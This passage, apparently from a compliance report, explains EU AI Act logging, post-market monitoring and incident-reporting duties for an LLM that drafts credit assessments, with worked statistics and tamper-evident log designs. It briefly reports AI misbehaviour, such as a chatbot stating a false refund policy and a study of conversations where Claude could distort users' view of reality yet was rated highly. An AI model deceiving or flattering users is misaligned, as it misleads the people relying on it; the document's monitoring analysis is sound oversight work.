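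Storage costs should not stop anyone. A vendor whose assistant drafts 20,000 assessments a day for all its customers, at 30 kB each, needs

20,000 × 30 kB × 183 days ≈ 110 GB

for six months, which fits on a memory card. Ten years would take about 2.2 TB. The figure covers text only. With five photographs of 2 MB per application, the images would add 200 GB a day, so the log would do better to hold a hash and a reference to the bank's loan file.

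### Why a rerun may give a different draft

Even with complete version information, an investigator may not be able to reproduce a language model's error by running the logged input again. *ComplianceAtlas* nonetheless flags logs whose version information does not make a result reproducible.

One reason is that the model may have changed. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a software vendor's page, warns that companies that offer models online alter the weights or the serving software without notice. Some return a code identifying the set-up with each answer, and the assistant should log it. The code can show that the set-up changed, but it cannot restore the old one.

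The other reason applies even when nothing has changed. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same text.

Rerunning a prompt with the same settings often doesn't reproduce the original text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment with an open-weight Qwen model of 235 billion parameters. The researchers entered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had the model write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would have matched less than 8%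 of the time. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 runs began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The cause is that computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can decide between them, and the rest of the text may then diverge. Thinking Machines found that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, a popular explanation, plays no part when a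 typical model generates text.

The researchers then rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, a set of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version. A vendor can therefore replay outputs exactly if it runs its own model, keeps the serving software as well as the weights, and accepts slower answers. A vendor that rents a model over the internet can only ask its supplier for exact replay.

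The experiment used one open-ended prompt, and a short draft with copied figures would probably vary less. Feynman's date of birth came out the same every time. But if a draft calls an income "regular" in one run and "irregular" in the next, the difference could matter a great deal to the applicant.

The assistant therefore has to store each output when it writes it, because a later rerun may not reproduce it. A rerun that gives a different output is no reason to doubt the log. Reruns are still useful for estimating how often an error occurs. If the wrong income appears in 30 of 100 reruns, the vendor has found a recurring weakness. Even if it appears in none, an error rate of 1% is still quite possible, which would mean 200 faulty drafts a day at 20,000 daily assessments.

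### Failures of delegation and oversight

Suppose the officer in the example had signed the draft unchanged. A log of inputs and outputs would show the wrong income, but not whether anyone had checked it or who at the bank was supposed to. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), calls this missing information the interaction-trace gap. It argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and the system, such as unclear roles or oversight that exists only on paper. It concludes that logs of system events are "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work that people and AI share.

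The paper proposes a minimum record with six elements. For the credit assistant, they might look like this:

| Element | Possible entry | Could the assistant record it automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority transitions | The officer passes the case to a senior colleague | Only if the handover happens in the software |
| Declared and observed role | The bank calls the tool a drafting aid, but officers sign 99% of drafts unchanged | The observed part, across many records |
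| Oversight checkpoints | The officer opened the payslip before signing | Yes |
| Repair episodes | The officer corrects the income and has the ratio recalculated | Yes |
| Grounding signals | The officer confirms which of two jobs is the main one | Yes, if the software asks |
| Final decision ownership | The name of the person who refused the loan | Only if the bank enters the decision there |

This is sound engineering advice, and most of it takes little work to follow. The legal claim is harder to sustain. Paragraph 2 requires traceability of "the functioning of a high-risk AI system", and a bank's chain of command is not obviously part of how its software functions. Paragraph 3 also counts against the argument, because it requires a record of who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. Some of the proposed entries describe conversations and decisions outside the assistant,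 which it cannot log automatically.

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a firm that set up Langfuse, an open-source tracing tool, to record its AI workflows. The tool recorded usage by customer organisation rather than by individual user. The paper counts this as a gap under paragraph 3(d), though it notes that the provision covers only certain systems. There is no gap under paragraph 3(d) unless the firm's product identifies people remotely by their biometric data.

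The paper's argument is stronger under paragraph 2(a). If the vendor's risk file lists officers signing without reading as a risk, then events that reveal this habit are relevant to identifying a risk, and the system must be able to record them. The bank's monitoring under Article 26(5) supports the same conclusion. On this reading, Article 12 can require oversight checkpoints and corrections in a product because of its particular risks, but it does not impose the same six elements on everyone.

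Article 14, on human oversight, may be a better legal basis for the rest. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) concludes that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and still fail as evidence that effective oversight was possible. Evidence of effective oversight may also fail to satisfy the recording duty, since *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that keeping a log is a different duty from Article 14. A complete record of officers approving every draft in four seconds would comply with Article 12 and help to prove a breach of Article 14. A long review time doesn't prove much either, because an officer can leave a draft open without reading it.

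The paper uses two illustrations, an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, although the airline's own web page ruled this out. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline liable. The dispute over responsibility fits the paper's concern with decision ownership, but the underlying error was a false statement. The passenger proved his case with a screenshot, and an ordinary log of the chatbot's output and the linked page would have exposed the error.

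### Personal data in the logs

A log detailed enough to explain a credit assessment also contains information about the applicant's finances. Bank statements may reveal payments to a clinic, a trade union or a church. Under Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and only for as long as it needs them. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, applicants can ask for a copy of the data about them, which would normally include the draft. The log also records the loan officer's speed and corrections, which a manager could treat as a measure of performance.

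During the six months, the bank has good grounds to refuse an applicant's request to erase the record, because the GDPR makes an exception for data that EU or national law obliges someone to keep. After that, the bank needs another reason to keep it. The appliedAI Institute's guide advises keeping logs for the longer of the periods that the AI Act and other laws require. But another law could also shorten the six-month minimum in Article 19, which applies "unless provided otherwise", in particular in data protection law.

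Flux Point Studios recommends logging only what the purposes in paragraph 2 require and using pseudonyms where possible. For the credit assistant, this could mean splitting the record. The vendor would keep times, versions, settings, error codes and a case number. The bank would keep the applicant's documents and the draft in the loan file, with stricter access and a fixed deletion date. A record under a case number is still personal data as long as someone can link the number to the applicant. Because the vendor could not see the documents, it would need the bank's help to investigate why the model misread them.

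Copyright litigation in the United States has shown that a retention schedule may do little to protect users. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 over the use of its articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted and data that privacy laws might require it to erase. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

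The newspaper needed the logs to check how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles, but the users were not parties to the case. A European bank could be in a similar position if its vendor sends applicants' payslips to an American model developer that keeps copies. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU or national law, so an American order does not qualify. The preservation order did not cover business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from retaining their data. Such a clause would protect the bank better than a promise to delete data after 30 days.

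### Protecting the log against changes

A log also needs protection from the people it might embarrass. After a complaint, an employee with access to the database could change €3,850 to €2,850 in the stored draft. Tamper-evident storage makes such a change detectable. In a common design, the hash of each record also depends on the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ),

where *r*ₙ is record number *n* and *H* is the hash function. Changing record 500 changes its hash and every later one, so a reader who recalculates the chain will find the break.

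An employee who controls the whole system could still recalculate the chain after making the change. The defence is to keep a signing key or a copy of the latest hash out of that person's reach. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* describes signed receipts for every action, with the signing key held outside the agent's control. The vendor could also send the latest hash to the bank each evening. The vendor could then no longer rewrite that day's log unnoticed, and the bank would not need to see any applicant's data.

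Help Net Security goes too far in claiming that any system built on these principles will meet the aim of Article 12. The article does not mention signatures or hashes, and a well-protected log of the wrong events would still fail paragraph 2. *Traccia* also goes too far in describing its stored evidence as a guaranteed faithful representation of the original interaction. A hash can establish only that the record has not changed since the program calculated the hash. If the assistant logged the wrong document, or a fault stopped it from logging at all, the chain would still look intact.

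If the bank erases an applicant's record, the chain can no longer be checked at that point, unless the vendor builds the chain from separate hashes of the records and keeps those hashes. But a short entry, such as an income, is easy to recover from its hash by hashing every likely figure and looking for a match. The vendor should therefore mix a random number into each hash and delete that number together with the record.

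### The logging standards

Two draft standards would make Article 12 more concrete. One is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. Voting on an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Adam Leon Smith, 2026) reports that the text had reached the final-draft stage by June. *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, still lists it as a final draft for European adoption.

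VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the draft that went to the vote. Under the draft, systems write log entries during routine operation, when automated monitoring detects something, and when people intervene, so it covers part of the interaction-trace gap. The entries include error codes, retries and recovery steps, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. The draft sets no format, but an annex offers a sample data structure.

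The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one. Earlier plans, recorded by the Serbian standards body ISS, put logging, transparency and human oversight into a single part. By July 2026 these had become three parts, all still in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The CEN-CENELEC draft of May 2026 follows the structure of Article 12. It has clauses on the events to log for each purpose in paragraph 2 and on storage, protection and privacy, as well as a separate clause on remote biometric identification. Under the draft, providers also keep reassessing which events to log. The draft is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to name the fields that a credit tool needs.

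CEN-CENELEC sent the draft logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, out for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish the final version on 30 May 2027, according to the standard's project page. The Official Journal would then have to cite it. If that took about three months, as it did for the quality management standard, the logging standard would be ready around the end of August 2027, three months before the credit rules start. The draft also relies on the unfinished risk management standard, so a delay to that standard could delay this one too. A vendor that waits for the final text would have little time to add a missing field to software that banks already use.

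## Monitoring data after release under Article 72

Article 72 of the EU AI Act makes the vendor responsible for monitoring the credit assistant after release. Test results from before release become less useful as the model developer updates its model, applicants send in different documents and loan officers get used to the drafts. A log entry describes only one application, so to find out whether the assistant is getting worse, the vendor has to check a sample of drafts against the applicants' documents and compare the result with the figures from before release.

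### What the provider has to monitor

Paragraph 1 of the amended Article 72, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires the provider to set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. The Act provides no scale for judging what is proportionate. A sensible provider would review more drafts if a missed error could lead to someone losing their home than if it could only delay a letter.

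Under paragraph 2, the monitoring system must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance for as long as the product is in use. A vendor that only waits for customers to report problems would hardly be collecting data actively. The data must let the provider evaluate whether the product still complies with all the requirements for high-risk systems, not only accuracy, so the vendor would also need to check that logs still arrive complete and that loan officers still review the drafts.

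Article 3(25) defines the purpose of post-market monitoring as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, so collecting figures that nobody acts on would not fit the definition. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system no longer complies must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Suppose the bank's fraud detector flags an application, and the flag leads the assistant to write a more guarded draft. A scoring model then uses both the flag and the draft. Each program could pass its own tests while the applicant is penalised twice for one flag. The vendor could check for this by removing the flag from a sample of applications and comparing the drafts written with and without it.

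The provider has to describe all this in a written plan. The plan is part of the technical documentation, so it must exist before the product goes on sale. Digital Policy Alert lists the monitoring duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in products under Section A of Annex I. That date is hard to reconcile with the later date for the rules that classify those products as high-risk, but the discrepancy doesn't affect a credit tool.

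### From a binding template to guidance

The original Article 72(3) required the Commission to adopt an implementing act by 2 February 2026, with a template for the monitoring plan and a list of elements that every plan had to include. Implementing acts are binding, and a committee of member states votes on them. The deadline passed while legislators were still negotiating the Digital Omnibus, which the Official Journal published on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template.

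The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) makes the case for the change. The Commission wanted uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. Businesses had told it that approaches to monitoring vary greatly between sectors. Their point is reasonable, since a plan for a machine's safety component would share few metrics with a plan for a tool that writes drafts. But a binding list could have required every plan to state a sample size and an alarm threshold without fixing either number.

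There is little evidence on cost. The Commission estimated that its AI proposal could save roughly €297 million to €433 million, but that estimate includes no savings from the monitoring change, for which the Commission had no reliable figures.

AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected to the whole package of amendments and rejected the Commission's view that they were technical and needed no impact assessment. Applied to Article 72, the strongest form of this objection is that a supervisor cannot tell which vendor's product is getting worse if each vendor defines an error differently. Small vendors also lose some certainty. In a Commission survey of companies that had pledged to comply early, 75% named ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance as a difficulty.

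The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to member states, referred to "voluntary guidance", and the proposal's recitals contained no promise of a template. The adopted text includes a template and a deadline, which meets part of the criticism. A vendor that departs from the template will probably have to explain why, so the template may work much like a binding one. Losing the compulsory list of elements is more serious, because a vendor can now leave out the measurement most likely to embarrass it.

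### Getting data from the bank

The vendor cannot see most of what it has to monitor, because the bank holds the payslips, the officers' corrections and the final decisions. Article 26(5) requires the bank to monitor the assistant on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, to inform the vendor (marked-up copy of the Act in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If the bank has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must warn the vendor and the authority and stop using the assistant.

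A bank that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law counts as having met the monitoring obligation. It is unclear whether compliance also satisfies the duties to warn and to suspend, which are in the same subparagraph.

Under Article 72, deployers "may" provide data, so the vendor must analyse information that the bank has no clear duty to hand over. The bank may refuse on grounds of confidentiality, or because it does not want a supplier to know how often its staff make mistakes. Data protection law is another obstacle, because a vendor that uses applicants' files for its own purposes, rather than on the bank's instructions, may take on a controller's full duties under the GDPR.

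The easiest solution is for the bank to send the vendor counts. Its staff would check a sample of drafts and report each month how many they checked, how many errors of each type they found and which version was running. No applicant's file would leave the bank. The vendor would learn whether errors had risen but not why, so it would also want to see a few redacted cases.

The vendor can write the monthly report into its instructions for use and its contract. A small vendor selling to a large bank may have to accept less data, and its plan should then record what it cannot observe. A vendor with several customers should track each one's results separately. If five equally large banks each have an error rate of 2% and the rate doubles at one of them, the combined rate rises only to 2.4%.

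### A plan for the credit assistant

Until the Commission's template appears, the vendor has to design its own plan. The plan below uses invented thresholds. A material error is one that could change the lending decision, such as a wrong debt figure.

| Quantity watched | Source and sample | Alarm | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a material error | Senior loan officers re-mark 390 random drafts a month | 13 or more errors | Head of quality | Review a second sample within a week; if it confirms the rise, restore the previous version |
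| Officers' corrections | Event logs, all drafts | Above 8% or below 3% in a week | Product manager | Read 50 drafts and sort the causes |
| Mix of documents | Document reader, all applications | Photographs above 40% | Data manager | Retest on photographs; send the worst to an officer |
| Accuracy on a fixed test | 1,000 stored applications, weekly and after each update | Significantly worse than at release | Lead engineer | Block or reverse the update |
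| Errors by group of applicants | Re-marked drafts, with extra ones from small groups, each quarter | One group's rate double another's | Compliance officer | Find the cause; have officers write that group's assessments meanwhile |
| Effect of other AI systems | 200 applications run with and without the fraud flag, each quarter | Flag changes the wording in more than 5% | Lead engineer | Hide the flag from the assistant |
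| Complaints and reversed refusals | Bank's complaints desk, all cases | One invented income or debt | Compliance officer | Reconstruct the case from the log; decide whether to report it |

The alarm for the correction rate needs a lower limit because a fall can be a sign of a problem. If officers correct 1% of drafts instead of 6%, while the re-marked sample contains as many errors as before, they have probably stopped reading the drafts.

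Each alarm's owner needs the authority to carry out the action. A product manager, for example, should be able to restore an old version without asking the sales director. The vendor should also set the thresholds before it sees the data, as it does for tests before release, or it will be tempted to explain away each bad month.

### How many drafts to review

Suppose 2% of drafts contained a material error at release, and the vendor wants to notice if the rate rises to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each period and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of drafts it needs is

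*n* = [*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²,

where *p*₀ is the old rate and *p*₁ the new one. The value of *z*₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, and *z*₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, the chance of detecting a real rise. This gives

*n* = (1.645 × 0.140 + 0.842 × 0.196)² / 0.02² ≈ 390.

Among 390 drafts, the vendor would expect about 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one, so the plan sets the alarm at 13. If a review takes ten minutes, the sample requires 65 hours of a senior officer's time per period.

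If each monthly check has a 5% risk of a false alarm and the assistant does not change, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The plan therefore responds to an alarm by first taking a second sample, not by shutting the assistant down. The vendor could instead use a 1% test, which cuts the yearly risk to 11% but requires about 600 drafts a month.

The formula treats the 2% as exactly known. If the vendor estimated the 2% from a sample, it would need about 900 drafts from each period for the same comparison.

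Small groups need their own samples. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, a random sample of 390 drafts contains only about 39 for self-employed applicants, far too few to detect a doubling in that group. A bank with 50,000 applications a year receives about 420 from self-employed people each month, so to sample 390 of their drafts it would have to review nearly all of a month's drafts for that group or spread the sample over a quarter.

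For some kinds of error the vendor hopes to find none at all, such as a debt that belongs to another applicant. As in tests before release, the 95% upper bound after *n* clean drafts is about 3/*n*. It is the *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If reviewers find no such errors in 3,000 drafts, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1%, which would still allow 50 a year at this bank. That bound holds only if reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 80%, it rises to about 0.125%. At 390 drafts a month, the vendor needs almost eight months to collect 3,000, and if the model changes during that time, the drafts collected before the change are evidence only about the old version.

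### Detecting drift

If the assistant deteriorates on the second day of the month, a monthly count can reveal it too late. A cumulative sum, a method from factory quality control, updates a score after every reviewed draft. To detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, the vendor adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.69 for each draft with an error, subtracts 0.02 for each correct one, and never lets the score go below zero. The score keeps falling back to zero at one error in 50 drafts, but at one in 25 it rises by about 0.2 every 25 drafts until it crosses the alarm limit. The vendor can choose that limit by simulating how often different limits would cause false alarms.

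Drift can also begin in the inputs, which the vendor can check without marking any drafts. Lenders often use the population stability index,

PSI = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) ln(*a*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the share of category *i* at release and *a*ᵢ its share now. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change. Suppose the share of applications that arrive as phone photographs rises from 30% to 45%. The index is 0.097, so there is no alarm. But if the assistant copies figures correctly in 94% of digital files and 80% of photographs, its expected accuracy has fallen from 89.8% to 87.7%. A general index does not take account of which inputs the product handles badly, so the plan sets a separate limit for photographs.

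### Observing use at scale

Reviewing a few hundred drafts will probably miss rare problems. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a random sample of 390 messages has an 82% chance of containing none. OpenAI also warned that when rates are this low, small differences in method can change the estimate a lot. Clinicians who rated the chatbot's answers agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases, so human judgement was not a firm standard either.

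An automated grader can read every draft, although its own errors limit what its counts are worth. It is useful for deciding which drafts people should read. Suppose a grader flags 126 of a month's 4,200 drafts. Reviewers read all of those and find 40 real errors, then read 264 of the others at random and find one. The estimated total is

40 + 4,074 × (1/264) ≈ 55 errors, or 1.3% of drafts.

With the same 390 reviews, the vendor finds 41 errors to learn from instead of about five. The estimate of total errors is rough, because a single error among 264 drafts is compatible with a total from about 40 to 125.

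Complaints are easy to collect and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. But applicants rarely see the draft, and one who gets a loan because the assistant overstated their income has no reason to complain. Satisfaction ratings can also mislead. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) used automated tools to study 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in about one in 1,300. Users tended to rate conversations with such potential more highly than others. A bank that monitored only its officers' ratings could likewise reward drafts that are pleasant to read and easy to sign.

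The best way to detect a change in the model itself is to repeat fixed tests on the same files. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave two versions of GPT-4 the same numbers and asked which were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, partly because the later version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. A vendor's carefully written prompt can lose its effect in the same way. Updates can also help, as GPT-3.5 improved on this task over the same period.

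A fixed test cannot detect a change in what people ask for. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) used automated classifiers to label about 1.1 million conversations, so no researcher had to read them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. A test built on the earlier mix of messages would have represented the later mix poorly. OpenAI's replay study showed that differences between test and live environments matter too.

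Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, lets a company study how people use its model while exposing less personal data. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, a program groups similar summaries, and a model names the groups. The system drops groups that contain too few users. On about 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy.

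The credit vendor could use such a tool to learn that a bank had begun using the assistant for small-business loans, which the vendor had never tested. The tool would be a poor way to find wrong income figures, because a summary of a draft does not show that the payslip had a different number, and the minimum group size removes the rare cases that matter most. The model still reads every applicant's data, so the bank needs a legal basis for the analysis under the GDPR.

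### When a model update requires a new assessment

Some alarms will follow an update to the underlying language model. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unforeseen change that affects its compliance or intended purpose. This applies even if only the current customer keeps using the system. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance, and replacing the model that writes every draft seems at least as significant.

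The definition of substantial modification does not depend on who makes the change. If the model developer alters the model without telling anyone, the vendor may unknowingly have a substantially modified product, and its main protection is then the weekly fixed test.

| Change to the assistant | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The vendor corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt, and test results stay the same | No new assessment |
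| The vendor installs a successor model that its first file foresaw, and the model passes the tests set out there | Probably no new assessment |
| The vendor switches to another developer's model that the file did not mention, and errors rise | New assessment |
| The developer changes the model unannounced, and accuracy falls below the declared level | New assessment, unless the vendor restores the old version |
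| The vendor adds a recommendation to approve or refuse the loan | New assessment, because the intended purpose changes |

These are interpretations of the Act, and the second is the least certain, because its explicit exemption for planned changes may not cover a replaced model. It is also unclear whether an unforeseen model that performs better "affects" compliance. The European Commission said it was preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

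In any of these cases the vendor has to compare the old and new versions, and a statistically insignificant difference does not prove that they are equally good. Suppose the vendor decides in advance to accept an increase in errors of at most one percentage point, and runs both versions on the same 1,000 applications. The new model gets 15 wrong that the old one got right, and 12 right that the old one got wrong. The error rate has risen by 0.3 points, with a standard error of about √(15 + 12)/1,000, or 0.52 points. The one-sided 95% upper limit is

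0.3 + 1.645 × 0.52 ≈ 1.2 points,

so the new model has not passed, although the difference could easily be chance. With the same proportions in 2,000 applications, the limit would be 0.9 points and it would pass. A vendor that writes this rule into its first file will find it much easier to argue that it foresaw the change.

### Monitoring by model developers

The developer of the underlying model may have its own monitoring commitment. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets it out in Measure 3.5 of the safety and security chapter. The chapter concerns only models with systemic risk, as its chairs explain in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

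Signatories gather information on a model's capabilities, behaviour and effects after release, and use it to judge whether the systemic risks are still acceptable. If they run products built on the model, such as a chatbot, they must monitor the model there too. The methods suggested in the Code include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, searches of public forums and malware collections, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs, but no particular method is compulsory.

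Measure 3.5 requires more outside scrutiny than Article 72, under which the vendor of a credit assistant need not let any outsider test its product after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released versions, including a version with the fewest safeguards and any written reasoning the model produces. They may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish what they find. The measure makes an exception for models that count as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

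Signatories record what they learn in the model report for the AI Office. They update the report when they have reason to believe that its safety argument no longer holds, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. They must also assign responsibility for monitoring within the company, and the European Commission published a checklist for this in October 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce their duties.

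The credit vendor gets little direct benefit from this. If a developer found through its monitoring that a new version misreads tables more often, Measure 3.5 would not require it to tell the vendor, because misread tables are not a systemic risk. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it cannot observe most of the model's use, and only the vendor and the bank will have records of how the model handles payslips.

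## Serious-incident reports and published failures

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any serious incident, including any it finds through monitoring, to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened. For credit tools, this duty will apply in practice from December 2027. For now, the best evidence of how language models fail in use comes from accounts that developers and testers chose to publish.

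### What makes an incident serious

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

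If the credit assistant invents a debt and the loan officer deletes it before deciding, the vendor does not have to report the error, however alarming it is.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines malfunction broadly to include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and any failure to reach the performance stated in the technical documentation. A malfunction counts as a cause of harm if the harm probably would not have occurred without it. Suppose an applicant earns €2,850 a month, the new mortgage would cost €700 a month, and the bank refuses anyone whose total repayments exceed 45% of income. The assistant reports existing repayments of €900 when the true figure is €400. This error raises the ratio from 39% to 56%, so the bank refuses a loan that its rule would have allowed.

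The causal link holds even though an officer signed, because the Commission's examples of indirect causation include a doctor who relies on a wrong analysis and a bank that refuses a loan because of a wrong credit score. The Commission would exclude incidents caused by users' unexpected mistakes, but the vendor listed officers signing without reading as a foreseeable misuse, so it would have little basis for calling that mistake unexpected.

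The refusal must also amount to one of the four harms. It does not damage property in the sense the Commission describes, so the only remaining possibility is an infringement of fundamental rights. The Commission would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with Charter rights "on a large scale", such as a credit scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region. On this reading of the definition, a single refusal caused by a misread debt is probably not reportable, but a pattern of worse drafts for applicants with foreign names would be.

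The words "on a large scale" do not appear in Article 3(49). The Commission added them because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. That is sensible, but a court could decide that one discriminatory refusal is enough to count as a serious incident, so the vendor would be wise to report a doubtful case.

### Deadlines and the investigation

The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than a fixed number of days after becoming aware of the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists similar deadlines for developers of general-purpose models.

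| Event | High-risk system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

A widespread infringement harms the collective interests of people in several member states. One form is a company engaging in the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at once. If an update made the assistant treat people with foreign names worse at banks in Portugal, Spain and France, the vendor might have two days to report it instead of 15. It is uncertain whether unfair lending harms a "collective interest", because the Commission's examples are the environment, public health and democratic institutions.

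The 15-day reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. A bank that investigated for ten days before telling the vendor could leave the vendor only five days to report. The Commission's draft would have the bank inform the vendor within 24 hours and take over the vendor's duties if the vendor doesn't answer within another 24 hours. A vendor short of time may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

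After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it passes reports about fundamental rights to the bodies that protect those rights. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the maximum fine for failing to report is the same as for breaching the provider's other main duties.

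Until it has informed the authority, the provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later analysis of the causes. The Commission's draft counts software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files as such alterations. This conflicts with the vendor's monitoring plan, under which the first response to a confirmed rise in errors is to restore the previous version. Strictly, the ban covers investigations and not repairs, but the draft does not make that distinction. The vendor can send a short initial report, save the faulty version with its settings and logs, and then restore the old one. If it rents the model, it may be unable to save the faulty version and will have only its own records.

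Banks already report major computer failures under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. If a provider is subject to equivalent reporting rules, Article 73(9) limits its AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights. A bank that had become the provider of its credit tool could rely on this limit, but a software vendor that is not a financial entity probably could not.

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. Lawyers expected a final version in time for August 2026, but none appears to have followed by early December. The draft still has empty bullet points where examples should go, and it does not specify how many people make a "large scale", a number the vendor needs to set its alarms.

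### Incidents involving general-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c) gives developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk a similar duty, which already applies. They must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had such mandates for general-purpose AI.

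Because the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, developers use Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice to work out what to report about a model. After the first report, they send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

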